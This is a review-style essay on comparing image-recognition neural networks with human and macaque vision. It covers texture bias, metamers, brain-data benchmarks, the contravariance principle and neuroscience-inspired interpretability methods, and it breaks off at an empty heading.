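*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known cue-conflict experiment. The experiment used style transfer, which gives one picture the surface appearance of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures into 1,280 images in 16 categories. All four networks tested had classified every original photograph and texture correctly, so a failure to recognise the objects could not explain any answers based on texture.

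People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of noise. The noise was there to limit feedback in the visual system, which the networks lacked. They then clicked on one of the 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

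People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Texture is a useful cue in ImageNet, which may explain why the networks learned to use it. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels but not the arrangement of the patches. The correct label was among its top five answers for 70% of ImageNet photographs. They then gave every photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. When they retrained the network on these stylised images, its top-five accuracy fell to 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images.

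A network can also contain information about shape without using it. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that the layers of convolutional networks represent both shape and texture, and that the preference for texture arises mainly in the final step, when the network chooses a label.

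Recent results show the same dependence on training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard vision networks still favour texture on a small cue-conflict dataset, while networks trained with guidance from language rely more on shape. In *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained on line drawings before colour photographs classified images by shape more often than one trained only on photographs. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar effect from training that imitates how human vision develops. These are all research networks, so their results are a poor guide to how the largest commercial systems would score.

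### Problems with the shape score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the cue-conflict test is unreliable. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%, although the second recognises far more of both. The score can also rise only because the network has got worse at recognising texture.

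Measured shape bias also depends on which labels the networks are allowed to give. Kim and colleagues tested a large group of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on the 2018 images. When the networks could give any label, 4% of their answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. When they were limited to a preselected set of labels, 20% matched the shape and 30% matched the texture. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with any label allowed and 40% with the preselected set.

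Many of the images are also hard for people. Kim and colleagues measured agreement between participants on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in the 2018 test but only 0.29 for the textures. Their replacement test uses 6,000 images that isolate either shape or texture, and agreement on these was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. It scores each cue separately by how high the network ranks the correct label among all labels.

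*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) raises a different problem with the 2018 images, in which the conflicting texture also fills the background. Removing the background texture raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. Some of the apparent gain from that training may therefore come from ignoring the background rather than from processing shape better.

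In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppress shape, texture or colour one at a time, instead of putting them in conflict, and test how much worse people and networks perform. By this measure, convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the details of a small part of an object. Modern architectures and training methods reduce that reliance considerably.

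The 2018 experiment is still good evidence that people and the networks of the time responded differently to the same images, but "texture bias" may be the wrong description of the difference. A network that recognises a cat by the curve of an ear and one that recognises it by its fur could both fail to use the outline of the whole animal, and the original score doesn't distinguish well between them.

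### Adversarial examples

Researchers have known for more than a decade that they can change a network's answer by altering an image so slightly that people see no difference. A single weighted sum is enough to show how this can work:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of an image's 10,000 pixels, where each pixel has a value between 0 and 1 and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the score, but together they add 1, which could easily be enough to change the label. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.01. Deep networks are more complicated, but backpropagation can calculate which way to change each pixel.

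In adversarial training, engineers generate such images while the network is learning and train it to give them their original labels. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that this makes networks harder to fool. In one test, each pixel could change by at most 4/255 of its range. Training with random changes of the same size protected networks less, as the cancellation in the example suggests.

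An adversarial example shows that the network's answer depends on some property of the image that people ignore or cannot see, but it reveals little about what that property is. Feather and colleagues note that it also does not show where in the network the difference arises, because only the final answer is tested. The comparison is also one-sided, because an attacker can read a network's weights but not a brain's. People may have similar weaknesses that nobody knows how to find.

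### Model metamers

Two physically different stimuli are metamers for a system if the system responds to them in the same way. The idea comes from the study of human perception, where two mixtures of light can contain different wavelengths and still look exactly the same colour.

Feather and colleagues applied the idea to networks. To make a metamer for a photograph, they:

1. Recorded the activity that the photograph produced at one stage of the network.
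2. Started with an image of random noise.
3. Repeatedly adjusted its pixels, leaving the network's weights alone, until it produced almost the same activity at that stage.
4. Checked that the match was far closer than between two random photographs, and that the network gave both images the same label.

In a network that passes information only forwards, images that produce the same response at one stage, called metamers, also produce the same response at every later stage. If the network ignores the same differences that people ignore, people should be able to recognise what a metamer shows. Participants saw photographs and metamers, and chose one of 16 categories for each.

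For all ten standard vision networks, people recognised fewer of the metamers from later stages, and by the last stages they were close to guessing. Many of these images looked like noise, although the network responded to them as it did to the original photograph. Training five of the networks on datasets larger than ImageNet did not prevent the decline in recognition. Networks trained without labels gave much the same result, as did two networks that recognised spoken words.

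Training on stylised images did not make the metamers more recognisable, although it had made networks rely more on shape. A network can therefore become more human-like on one test without doing so on another. Adversarial training did make the metamers more recognisable, but those from late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, how well a network resisted attacks did not predict how recognisable its metamers were (correlation 0.31, not statistically significant).

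Brain-Score also did not separate the networks with recognisable metamers from the rest. Its correlations with metamer recognisability were modest for V4 and IT, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. Three of the first five networks had ranked first, second and fourth on the neural benchmark.

Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers as well. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences specific to that network, in addition to those the task requires it to ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this conclusion. Metamers generated from the late stages of single networks were again unrecognisable, but images optimised for several networks in turn could look natural and recognisable.

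The search method also affects which images are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search on the late layers of standard networks and found images that were further from the original photograph than metamers are, but that other networks recognised far more often. The images that a network treats alike therefore include sensible variations as well as noise, so a few strange examples give an incomplete picture of what it has learned. The network still falls short as a model of human vision, because people would have to recognise all of its metamers, including the noisy ones.

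People might have peculiarities of their own, in which case unrecognisable metamers would be normal for any recognition system. Feather and colleagues doubt this because changes to training and architecture considerably reduced the networks' peculiarities. They cannot test it directly, since making metamers this way requires access to the system's internal responses. *MAME* describes a search for metamers guided by human judgments instead.

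### What the brain data leave unexplained

Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) connect the mismatch in features to brain activity in an older study, *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components of human ventral-stream*. They analysed magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from 15 people who looked at 92 pictures of faces, bodies, animals and objects. MEG measures the magnetic fields of brain activity millisecond by millisecond.

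They compared two explanations of these responses by using each to predict how different the brain's responses to each pair of pictures would be. One explanation used the layers of two networks with a design inspired by the monkey visual cortex. The other used 229 labels that people had given to the pictures, 119 for features such as "furry" or "ear" and 110 for categories such as "dog".

In the early areas V1 to V3, the networks explained more than the labels from 66 to 128 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and again after about 420 milliseconds. In the higher areas, including the inferior temporal cortex, the labels explained more for most of the time between 146 and 488 milliseconds. In these areas, the networks explained nothing beyond what the labels explained. The labels' advantage came from the names of object parts and basic categories, such as "face".

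The result suggests that the higher areas represent parts and categories in a way that these networks don't capture. But the comparison favours the labels, because Jozwik and colleagues could give each of the 229 labels its own weight, whereas all the units in a network layer had to share one. Storrs and colleagues had found that reweighting the features within layers greatly improved a network's match to IT. The labels also came from people who had looked at the pictures, so they describe what the higher areas represent but don't explain how a brain derives that representation from an image.

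The study by de Paolis and colleagues (April 2026) looks at texture from the other side. It asks whether networks group textures as people do, instead of how much they rely on texture to recognise objects. They used 5,640 photographs in 47 classes based on words such as "striped", "scaly" and "woven", and described each photograph by how a network's feature maps vary together:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₘ Fᵢₘ Fⱼₘ

Here Fᵢₘ is the activity of feature i at position m. Suppose one feature has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions. G for the pair is 2 if a second feature has the same values, and 0 if its values are 0, 1, 0, 1. Rearranging both features' values across positions in the same way does not change G, so G measures which features occur together but not where.

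An algorithm then sorted the photographs into 47 groups by the similarity of these descriptions. A perfect match with the human classes would give about 5.5 bits of mutual information. The best layer across 12 networks reached about 2.7 bits. Networks with higher Brain-Scores did no better, with a correlation of −0.13 for the overall score and −0.10 for the IT score.

With 12 networks, a correlation would have to be at least 0.58 in size to be statistically significant, so the study can rule out a strong relation but not a moderate one. All 12 are also older convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The study does show that a network can score highly for object recognition without representing textures as people do, even though the ventral stream probably handles both.

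### Testing an explanation on people and macaques

Most of the evidence so far comes from looking for differences between people and networks. *MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for agreement by testing whether the parts of a photograph that matter to a network are also the parts that people and macaques need.

Researchers in explainable AI often describe a network's decision with an attribution map, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed. Muzellec and colleagues found that changing the method used to calculate the map alters it more than switching to a separately trained copy of the network does. Nobody can calculate such a map for a brain, so in MAPS, the researchers show people photographs with only the highest-scoring pixels kept, and compare their accuracy on each masked photograph with their accuracy on the original. If the explanation of the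 network's decision also holds for people, the same photographs should be easy or hard for them with and without the mask.

The first test used pairs of networks, whose attribution maps could be compared directly. Across 11 networks and 12 ways of making maps, networks that gave similar answers to the masked images usually had similar maps. The best method, which averages maps over several noisy copies of the image, produced a mean correlation of 0.73 between the answers of two networks. The worst produced 0.66, so the methods differed little by this measure.

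Fifty-six people then saw photographs for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects each had shown. When only the top 5% of pixels remained, selected with the best method and the network most similar to people, they were right 84% of the time, against 50% for guessing. High accuracy alone doesn't prove much, because people were right 93% of the time when the researchers cut out the whole object, but the pattern of easy and hard images then correlated at only 0.38 with the original pattern.

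Researchers usually find the pixels people need with a method called Bubbles, which shows people a photograph through randomly placed holes. This took about 36,000 trials for 40 photographs. The masks from MAPS gave higher accuracy than those from Bubbles. They also scored higher on preserving the pattern, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

Muzellec and colleagues also tested two macaques on the original photographs. The network's answers to masked images matched the monkeys' performance better with the best attribution method than with the worst. The same was true when they compared the network's answers with what a simple decoder could read from the monkeys' IT neurons. They report a similar advantage for people, with p = 0.009, but their test statistic corresponds to a p of about 0.06 even on the more lenient one-sided test.

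MAPS is good evidence that some networks and primates use many of the same regions of a photograph. It is weaker evidence that they use the same features, because a region contains several features. If a person and a network both need the pixels on a dog's head, the person could be using the shape of the muzzle and the network the texture of the fur. Unlike a mask, a cue-conflict image could show which of these features each is using.

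### Experiments or prediction contests

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues that such mismatches reveal a fault in how the field judges its models. Benchmarks like Brain-Score average over images that differ in shape, colour, size and much else. The paper recommends judging networks by controlled experiments instead, in which researchers change one suspected cause and check whether people and networks react in the same way. It raises three objections to relying on prediction.

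A model can predict a system well without sharing its mechanism. A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, but nobody would learn about gears and springs by opening it. An experiment with recordings from macaques shows the same problem in neural networks. Researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs so that the position of the patch indicated the category, and a network learned to classify by the patches. They chose the positions so that categories with very different responses in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex had patches far apart. On representational similarity analysis, the network matched IT as well as networks trained on ImageNet and ordinary photographs did, even though it relied on the patches.

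Secondly, a score gives little guidance about what to change. If a network explains half of the variance in IT, the unexplained half could be due to the training images, the goal, the lack of feedback or something else. A network that labels a cat with elephant skin an elephant has a more specific fault, which researchers can try to correct.

The third objection is that prediction contests exclude theories that cannot take a photograph as input. Recognition by components, a psychological theory from the 1980s, explains many findings about how people identify objects by their parts, but it would score zero on Brain-Score because nobody can run it on the benchmark's images.

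Bowers and colleagues also give practical reasons for distrusting the rankings. Brain-Score had two benchmarks for V1 at the time, and networks' scores on them correlated at only 0.42. One network ranked in the top 10 on the first and outside the top 110 on the second.

Defenders of deep networks can reasonably reply that these networks are a way to write down many theories of vision rather than a single theory, because changing the training images, the goal or the architecture produces a different model. One network's failure is then a reason to build a better one. The 2018 paper that found the texture mismatch also traced it to the training images and removed much of it without changing the architecture. Metamers can also guide improvements. Feather and colleagues found that correcting a flaw in how a network shrinks its feature maps made metamers from its middle stages much more recognisable,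 but not those from its last stages, which therefore still need work.

Defenders can also say that predicting responses to ordinary images is part of what a theory of vision has to do. People recognise things in cluttered scenes, and a theory that takes no images as input cannot be tested on those scenes. Researchers can run both kinds of test on a network, because they can give it the images from any experiment. Brain-Score already includes data from experiments with 17 image manipulations. Bowers and colleagues complain that it averages the results, but its organisers could report them separately without giving up prediction.

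The clock analogy is somewhat unfair. Two clocks have to agree on only one quantity, whereas a network has to predict responses at many recording sites to many new images, and far fewer wrong models could do that. The network that read pixel patches could succeed only if the test images also contained those patches, so better test images would reveal its reliance on them.

These replies show that deep networks can be useful models and that researchers can use their failures to improve them. But the replies don't justify inferring shared features from a high prediction score, as premise 2 would require. Closing one gap between networks and people is also little evidence that the others have closed. Networks trained on stylised images, for example, still have metamers that people can't recognise.

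### Features nobody would think to look for

Bowers and colleagues describe another experiment in which researchers inserted a single pixel into photographs so that it correlated with each photograph's category. The networks learned to classify the photographs by the pixel, even when people could barely see it.

This difference is a problem for anyone who tries to explain a network by starting from how people do the task. If a network doesn't recognise faces by the eyes, ears and noses in Rabiza's example, a researcher following his plan will look for parts of the network that don't exist, or find units that respond to noses but don't affect the answer. The network's resemblance to the brain suggests hypotheses, but some of them will be wrong.

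Cue-conflict images and stimulus models can test only the features that somebody chose to vary. Feather and colleagues designed metamers partly to avoid this limit. The search for metamers starts from the network's own activity, so nobody has to guess which features matter. A person still has to work out what the resulting images have in common, which is hard when they look like noise.

The features a network relies on also depend on its field of use. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images relied most on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more heavily on texture. A researcher who had studied only networks for everyday photographs would start with the wrong hypothesis about one used on medical scans.

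## Tests of whether brain and network share an algorithm

Two systems can respond to the same features and still reach their answers in different ways. They share an algorithm, the third degree in Schyns, Snoek and Daube's scheme, only if their intermediate states correspond and each system moves from one state to the next by the same kind of step. Researchers can't establish this by comparing inputs and outputs alone, however many they compare.

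### Two ways to sort a list

Suppose two programs sort the list 3 1 4 2 from smallest to largest. One uses selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest number in the unsorted part of the list and swaps it with the first number in that part. The other uses insertion sort, which takes each number in turn, starting with the second, and moves it left past any larger numbers.

| | Selection sort | Insertion sort |
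|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 1 4 2 | 3 1 4 2 |
| After pass 1 | 1 3 4 2 | 1 3 4 2 |
| After pass 2 | 1 2 4 3 | 1 3 4 2 |
| After pass 3 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

Both programs sort every list correctly, so their outputs never differ. Feather and colleagues regard comparing internal activity as a test at Marr's algorithmic level. This gets closer to the algorithm than comparing outputs does, but a researcher who looked at the two programs only after the first pass would still find a perfect match.

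An intervention can distinguish the programs even at that point. Changing the first number to 5 after the first pass makes both lists 5 3 4 2. Selection sort never goes back to a position it has filled, so it ends with 5 2 3 4. Insertion sort moves the 2 past all the larger numbers and ends with 2 5 3 4.

Whether these two programs count as different algorithms depends on the description. Both build up a sorted section at the front of the list, one number at a time, and someone who described them only that way would call them the same algorithm.

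### Brain activity in place of a layer

Regression scores count any activity that varies together in a brain area and a network layer, even if it has no effect on what either system decides. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, proposed a stricter test. If a layer corresponds to a brain area, activity from that area should be able to take the layer's place, and the rest of the network should still recognise the object. The test has four steps:

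1. Show a photograph to a person or monkey and record the activity r in one brain area.
2. Run the same photograph through VGG-16, a convolutional network, and record the activity of one layer.
3. Fit a linear map W that turns r into the layer's activity, using seven eighths of the images.
4. For each remaining image, put Wr into the layer in place of its normal activity and let the later layers produce a label.

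The network normally computes g′(g(image)), where g is the layers up to the chosen one and g′ is the rest. The test instead computes g′(Wr), so the later layers receive only the information about the photograph that passed through the brain.

Sexton and Love used three existing datasets. Two contained fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs, one with 1,916 images from 958 categories and the other with 1,200 images from 150 categories. For these, the score measures how often the network gives the right category a higher probability, for example a higher "car" probability to a car than to a dog, averaged over pairs of categories. Guessing gives 0.5. The third dataset came from electrodes in V4 and IT of two macaques, which had seen 3,200 images of 64 objects. Those objects didn't fit the network's labels, so they compared the label probabilities the network produced from the image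 with those it produced from the neurons.

In all three datasets, every brain area, even V1, drove the network best through a late layer. The usual pairing of early areas with early layers and late areas with late layers did not appear. Sexton and Love did find this pairing when they applied Brain-Score's regression to the monkey recordings, so the recordings themselves were not unusual.

The trained network contributed a good deal to these results. Standard classifiers that worked directly from the fMRI data did no better than chance, and in one dataset they had only two photographs per category to learn from. VGG-16 had already learned from about a million photographs which differences between images matter. The translation from brain to network worked even for categories that were not used to fit it.

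Sexton and Love attribute the two patterns to feedback. Most V4 activity follows simple properties of the image, so regression pairs V4 with an earlier layer. A smaller part carries category information, which they think arrives from IT, and only this part helps the network choose a label.

They tested the idea using the timing of activity in the monkey recordings, in steps of 10 milliseconds. They used Granger causality, which tests whether one area's past activity improves a prediction of a second area's activity beyond what the second area's own past provides. In raw firing rates, V4 activity predicted IT activity first. When they instead measured how well each area could drive the network's answer, IT predicted V4 first, and later each area predicted the other.

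We would expect this if IT sent category information back to V4. But Granger causality is a pattern in recordings, and a third area that sent signals to both, reaching IT first, could produce the same pattern. A better test would be to block the feedback and check whether V4 loses the information. If IT does send this information back, a one-way network such as VGG-16 does not follow the brain's steps, even where its features match the brain's.

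Late layers may also have done best because they need much less detailed data. An early layer holds a fine-grained map of the image, which noisy recordings may be unable to supply. Sexton and Love reply that nobody should claim a correspondence based on recordings that can't stand in for the layer's activity. That is a fair reply to researchers who had claimed one, but a failure at an early layer could still be due to the recordings rather than the brain area.

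They also replaced the brain data with the photographs' own pixels, compressed to 1,200 numbers. The network then did best when these were fed in at an early layer, so the procedure does not always favour late ones. In a second check, they added random noise to an early layer, and later layers reduced its effect. Neither check fully answers the objection, because the pixels had no measurement noise and errors in translating brain activity are unlikely to be random in the way the added noise was.

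Another limit would remain even with better recordings, because one system can sometimes use another's intermediate state even though the two follow different steps. This happens with the sorting programs. After two passes, selection sort has 1 2 4 3, and insertion sort can take over for the last pass and correctly produce 1 2 3 4. The reverse exchange fails, because selection sort turns insertion sort's 1 3 4 2 into 1 3 2 4. Similarly, V1 activity that can drive a late layer must carry some usable information about the category, but V1 need not do what the late layer does.

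Colaço and colleagues read the result more narrowly, as an objection to anyone who attributes the response profiles of successive layers to the visual system. This reading seems right. The result is less of a problem for a modeller who claims only that networks and brains both process images in stages.

### Images designed to drive neurons

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network to control neural activity in macaque V4. Grujičić and Illari describe the experiment in detail in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*. Bashivan and colleagues first used an ordinary regression to predict responses at V4 sites from the units of a network layer. They then kept the regression weights fixed and had an algorithm search for a new image with the desired predicted response. In one condition, they aimed to drive a site above its highest response to natural images, and in the other,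 to activate one site while keeping the rest of the recorded sites quiet.

When the monkeys saw the synthetic images, their neurons responded largely as intended. The network also predicted the neurons' responses to these images, which looked nothing like its training photographs. According to Colaço and colleagues, its predictions were much better than those of traditional models from the psychology of vision.

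This is a harder test than predicting responses to more photographs, because a network that relied on an accidental feature of photographs would probably fail once the images stopped looking like photographs. But it is weaker evidence about the algorithm, because anything that correctly predicts a site's response to every image could be used to control the site, whatever steps it took to make the prediction. For example, insertion sort could predict every output of selection sort, even though the two algorithms sort in different ways.

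Grujičić and Illari raise two further doubts. The experiment pushed neurons above their normal range, so it may not show how they contribute to ordinary vision. Nobody traced the effects of the altered activity beyond V4, either on later areas or on the monkeys' ability to recognise anything, whereas neuroscientists who damage or silence part of a brain usually want to know the effect on behaviour. Bashivan and colleagues regard control as one test of understanding, but Grujičić and Illari point out that the knowledge used to control the neurons was in the model, so the researchers did not need to know what the neurons do for recognition.

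The two experiments also matched V4 to layers at different depths in a network. Bashivan and colleagues controlled V4 with a middle layer, whereas Sexton and Love got their best results for V4 with a late layer. Grujičić and Illari treat this as a serious problem because a mechanistic explanation has to assign each operation to a part. They conclude that the experiments have improved prediction and control but have not yet explained object recognition. They recommend building networks around an explicit hypothesis about which layer stands for which area, instead of looking for the match afterwards.

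The conflict may be less severe than they suggest. The mapping in one experiment had to predict everything that makes a V4 site fire, while the mapping in the other used only what helps a network choose a label. Both could be correct for their own purpose. But then "this layer corresponds to V4" means two different things, and neither is enough to show that the layer does V4's job in the same way V4 does.

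A fuller test would change activity in a small patch of cortex, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the two systems then make the same mistakes. Bashivan and colleagues changed activity in the brain but did not measure the effect on behaviour. Sexton and Love did measure an effect on decisions, but only on those made by the network.

### Grujičić's argument against mechanistic explanation

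In earlier work of her own, Grujičić argued that convolutional networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition. The first half of the argument has four premises:

1. A model explains recognition mechanistically only if its main working parts correspond to the parts of the brain that produce recognition.
2. Much of the evidence for such a correspondence comes from representational similarity analysis.
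3. This analysis needs a measure of how different two patterns of activity are, and different measures treat different properties of the activity as the important ones.
4. Researchers have not settled which of those properties recognition depends on.

It follows that the evidence does not show that networks contain the brain's actual mechanism.

A small example supports the third premise. Suppose three units respond to an orange with activities of 1, 2 and 3, to a pear with 2, 4 and 6, and to a car with 3, 2 and 1.

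| Pair | 1 − correlation | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Orange and pear | 0 | 3.7 |
| Orange and car | 2 | 2.8 |

The orange is closer to the pear by correlation, because their patterns are the same and only the overall level differs. It is closer to the car by Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers. Someone who uses correlation implicitly assumes that later brain areas ignore the overall level of activity.

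The choice of measure has affected real conclusions. Ramírez and colleagues (2014) recorded from the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, while people saw faces turned to five different angles. With correlation, the results favoured neurons that each prefer a single view over neurons that respond alike to mirror-image views, such as faces turned 45 degrees to the left and to the right. With Euclidean distance, the results fitted both explanations equally well.

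The second half of Grujičić's argument concerns a weaker kind of explanation, one that shows only how recognition might possibly work:

5. A model does this only if it narrows down the mechanisms worth investigating.
6. Engineers build current networks with few constraints from biology, so the same network fits incompatible accounts of how activity carries information.

She concludes that networks don't provide this kind of explanation either. She contrasts them with Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, which is far simpler than any real city but picks out one possible cause, people's wish not to be in a local minority.

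The first half seems sound as a criticism of one kind of evidence, but it doesn't cover the intervention experiments, which Grujičić set aside there. The fourth premise could also become false. Grujičić suggests checking whether networks that score as similar on a measure also make similar errors, and researchers have begun to do something close to this. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which representational similarity analysis tracked similarities in networks' behaviour better than regression did. However, they warn that many of the networks in that study had random filters or performed poorly.

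The second half is less convincing. A working network shows that layers of local filters, pooling and training on examples are enough to label photographs, which many researchers once doubted. As Grujičić says, this doesn't settle how the brain codes information, but it does make some mechanisms more worth investigating than others.

### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, take the opposite view. They respond to critics who worry that networks mimic performance without shedding light on the brain, and they widen the account of how a model can map onto a mechanism. A companion paper gives a reason to expect a match in the first place, the contravariance principle. The argument has three premises:

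1. One task is harder than another if every system that can do it can also do the other. A harder task therefore never has more solutions.
2. Recognising objects in natural scenes is hard enough to leave few kinds of solution.
3. Brains and networks solve nearly the same task under similar enough constraints.

So the brain and the network probably share whatever success depends on. The paper compares this with fins, which evolved separately in several lines of swimming animals. It also gives a thought experiment in which many very different networks could tell apart two simple shapes on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs into a thousand categories.

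The first premise is true by definition, as the paper acknowledges, but having fewer solutions does not always make them more alike. There are 2,001 whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. Requiring the square to be 1,000,000 leaves only −1,000 and 1,000, the two that are furthest apart.

To support the second premise, the paper cites the many failed attempts at computer vision and the claim that evolution and engineering arrived at similar solutions independently. They were not fully independent, because the layers and local filters of convolutional networks came from research on the visual cortex. The failed attempts suggest that good solutions are hard to find, but they are weaker evidence of how many exist, since engineers may have searched only a small part of the possibilities.

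The third premise is an empirical claim, and the paper acknowledges that it may not hold. Evolution works with particular materials and a limited energy supply, and a structure may survive through historical accident when others would have worked as well. Feather and colleagues likewise argue that the best way for a system to represent the world depends on its constraints, and that researchers don't yet know which biological constraints matter.

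If the principle held for ImageNet, networks that are more accurate on ImageNet should also be better models of the ventral stream. Early results fitted this prediction, and Yamins and Nayebi still cite the trend as something to explain. But Linsley and colleagues found that, among the most accurate networks, higher accuracy went with a worse match to monkey IT. A defender of the principle could reply that networks can do well on ImageNet by using shortcuts that are useless outside a photograph collection, so it is not the task brains evolved to do. That reply would keep the principle but give up the third premise.

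### Theorems for minimal networks

Yamins and Nayebi have tried to express the principle mathematically. They distinguish two ways layers can match. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's activity into the other's, much as in regression. In strong alignment, individual units match one to one, apart from their order and scale.

Weak alignment can provide some evidence about single units, because the cut-off at zero applied to each unit's value limits how freely regression can mix them. Suppose two units in network A carry the values x and y, and two in network B carry x + y and x − y. Before the cut-off, each pair can be calculated from the other. After it, network A gives 0 and 0 both for an input with x = −1 and y = 0 and for one with x = 0 and y = −1. Network B gives 0 and 0 for the first input but 0 and 1 for the second. No map can recover B's outputs from A's,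 because A's outputs no longer distinguish the two inputs.

If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after such a step, then, the units that matter must already have matched. Yamins and Nayebi prove that

share of matched units ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number whose cut-offs the task forces it to use. If a task forces a layer of 100 units to use at least 60, at least 60% of them have a counterpart in the other network. A harder task raises m, and so raises the guaranteed match.

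A second theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at the end, and neither has redundant units, they must also match at every earlier layer. There are exceptions, but a random choice of weights would almost never produce one.

Real networks never match exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version, in which the possible mismatch grows with each step back towards the early layers. If each of ten steps could double the error, the squared error in the formula would grow about a million times, and the theorem might guarantee nothing about the early layers. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated how fast the error grows in standard networks. They also leave open whether real brains and networks contain redundant units, and whether training tends to produce the rare exceptions. Until researchers answer these questions, Yamins and Nayebi's conclusion that convergence is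 "probably inevitable" applies to idealised networks, and only tentatively to brains.

The theory also bears on Grujičić's complaint about measures. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that researchers stop looking for the right measure, because on hard tasks a network that matches the brain by a loose measure must also match it by a strict one. But they exclude the usual form of representational similarity analysis because it is sensitive to how many units of each kind a network has, as in Storrs and colleagues' example of the edge detectors. They propose removing duplicate units before comparing. Grujičić's criticism of how researchers use the analysis therefore still applies, even under a theory that expects brains and networks to converge.

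### How finely to count solutions

Whether a hard task has few solutions depends on what counts as one solution. A layer of ten units can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes, as long as the connections move with the units. If the units have a cut-off at zero, multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number also leaves the computation unchanged. So if each different set of weights counts as a solution, even the hardest task has infinitely many.

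Defenders of the principle can answer that these differences don't matter because the principle concerns only similarities relevant to the function. This is reasonable for the order of units, but it could make the principle empty. If "relevant" means whatever all successful systems share, then successful systems converge by definition. Selection sort and insertion sort would converge because both build up a sorted stretch at the front, and every difference between them would be irrelevant.

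The evidence for convergence between artificial networks depends on whether researchers compare their activity or their weights. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments by Ann Huang and colleagues (2025) on recurrent networks, in which harder tasks made the networks' activity unfold more similarly over time but made their weights differ more. Yamins and Nayebi say their theory predicts this, since many sets of weights can carry out the same computation.

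The theorems avoid the circularity because they fix the level of description in advance. They require units to match one to one, apart from order and scale, and two networks that give the same answers could still fail that test. To apply the same standard to an algorithm, researchers would have to specify in advance which intermediate states count and which changes to them should alter the outcome. They are still trying to identify those states for object recognition in the brain.

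## Neuroscience methods applied to artificial networks

Researchers can read every intermediate state of a trained network and change any of them, which they cannot do in a brain. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that experimenters can record every weight and activation, and conclude that the obstacle to a theory of deep learning is the networks' complexity rather than any difficulty in observing them. Neuroscientists have long studied a complex system while seeing only a small part of it, and several of their methods now have close counterparts in AI.

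Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe their work on networks as inspired by neuroscience and cellular biology, because they treat single units and even single weights as worth serious study. Kästner and Crook agree that some methods have direct counterparts in neuroscience, but the likeness that interests them is in the overall research strategy. Five methods are close enough to compare:

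| Method on brains | Counterpart in a network | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning curve of one cell | Tuning curve of one unit; feature visualisation | What makes the unit active | The unit may also respond to something nobody tried |
| Decoding from many cells or voxels | Linear probe | What information a layer contains | The network may not use the information |
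| Lesion | Ablation | Whether behaviour depends on a part | Other parts may do the same job |
| Electrical stimulation | Activation steering | Whether changing activity changes behaviour | The new state may be one that no input produces |
| Sparse coding of images | Sparse autoencoder | Candidate parts spread over many units | The parts found depend on the settings |

Representational similarity analysis also works on both kinds of system, but researchers mostly use it to compare them.

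### Tuning curves and feature visualisation

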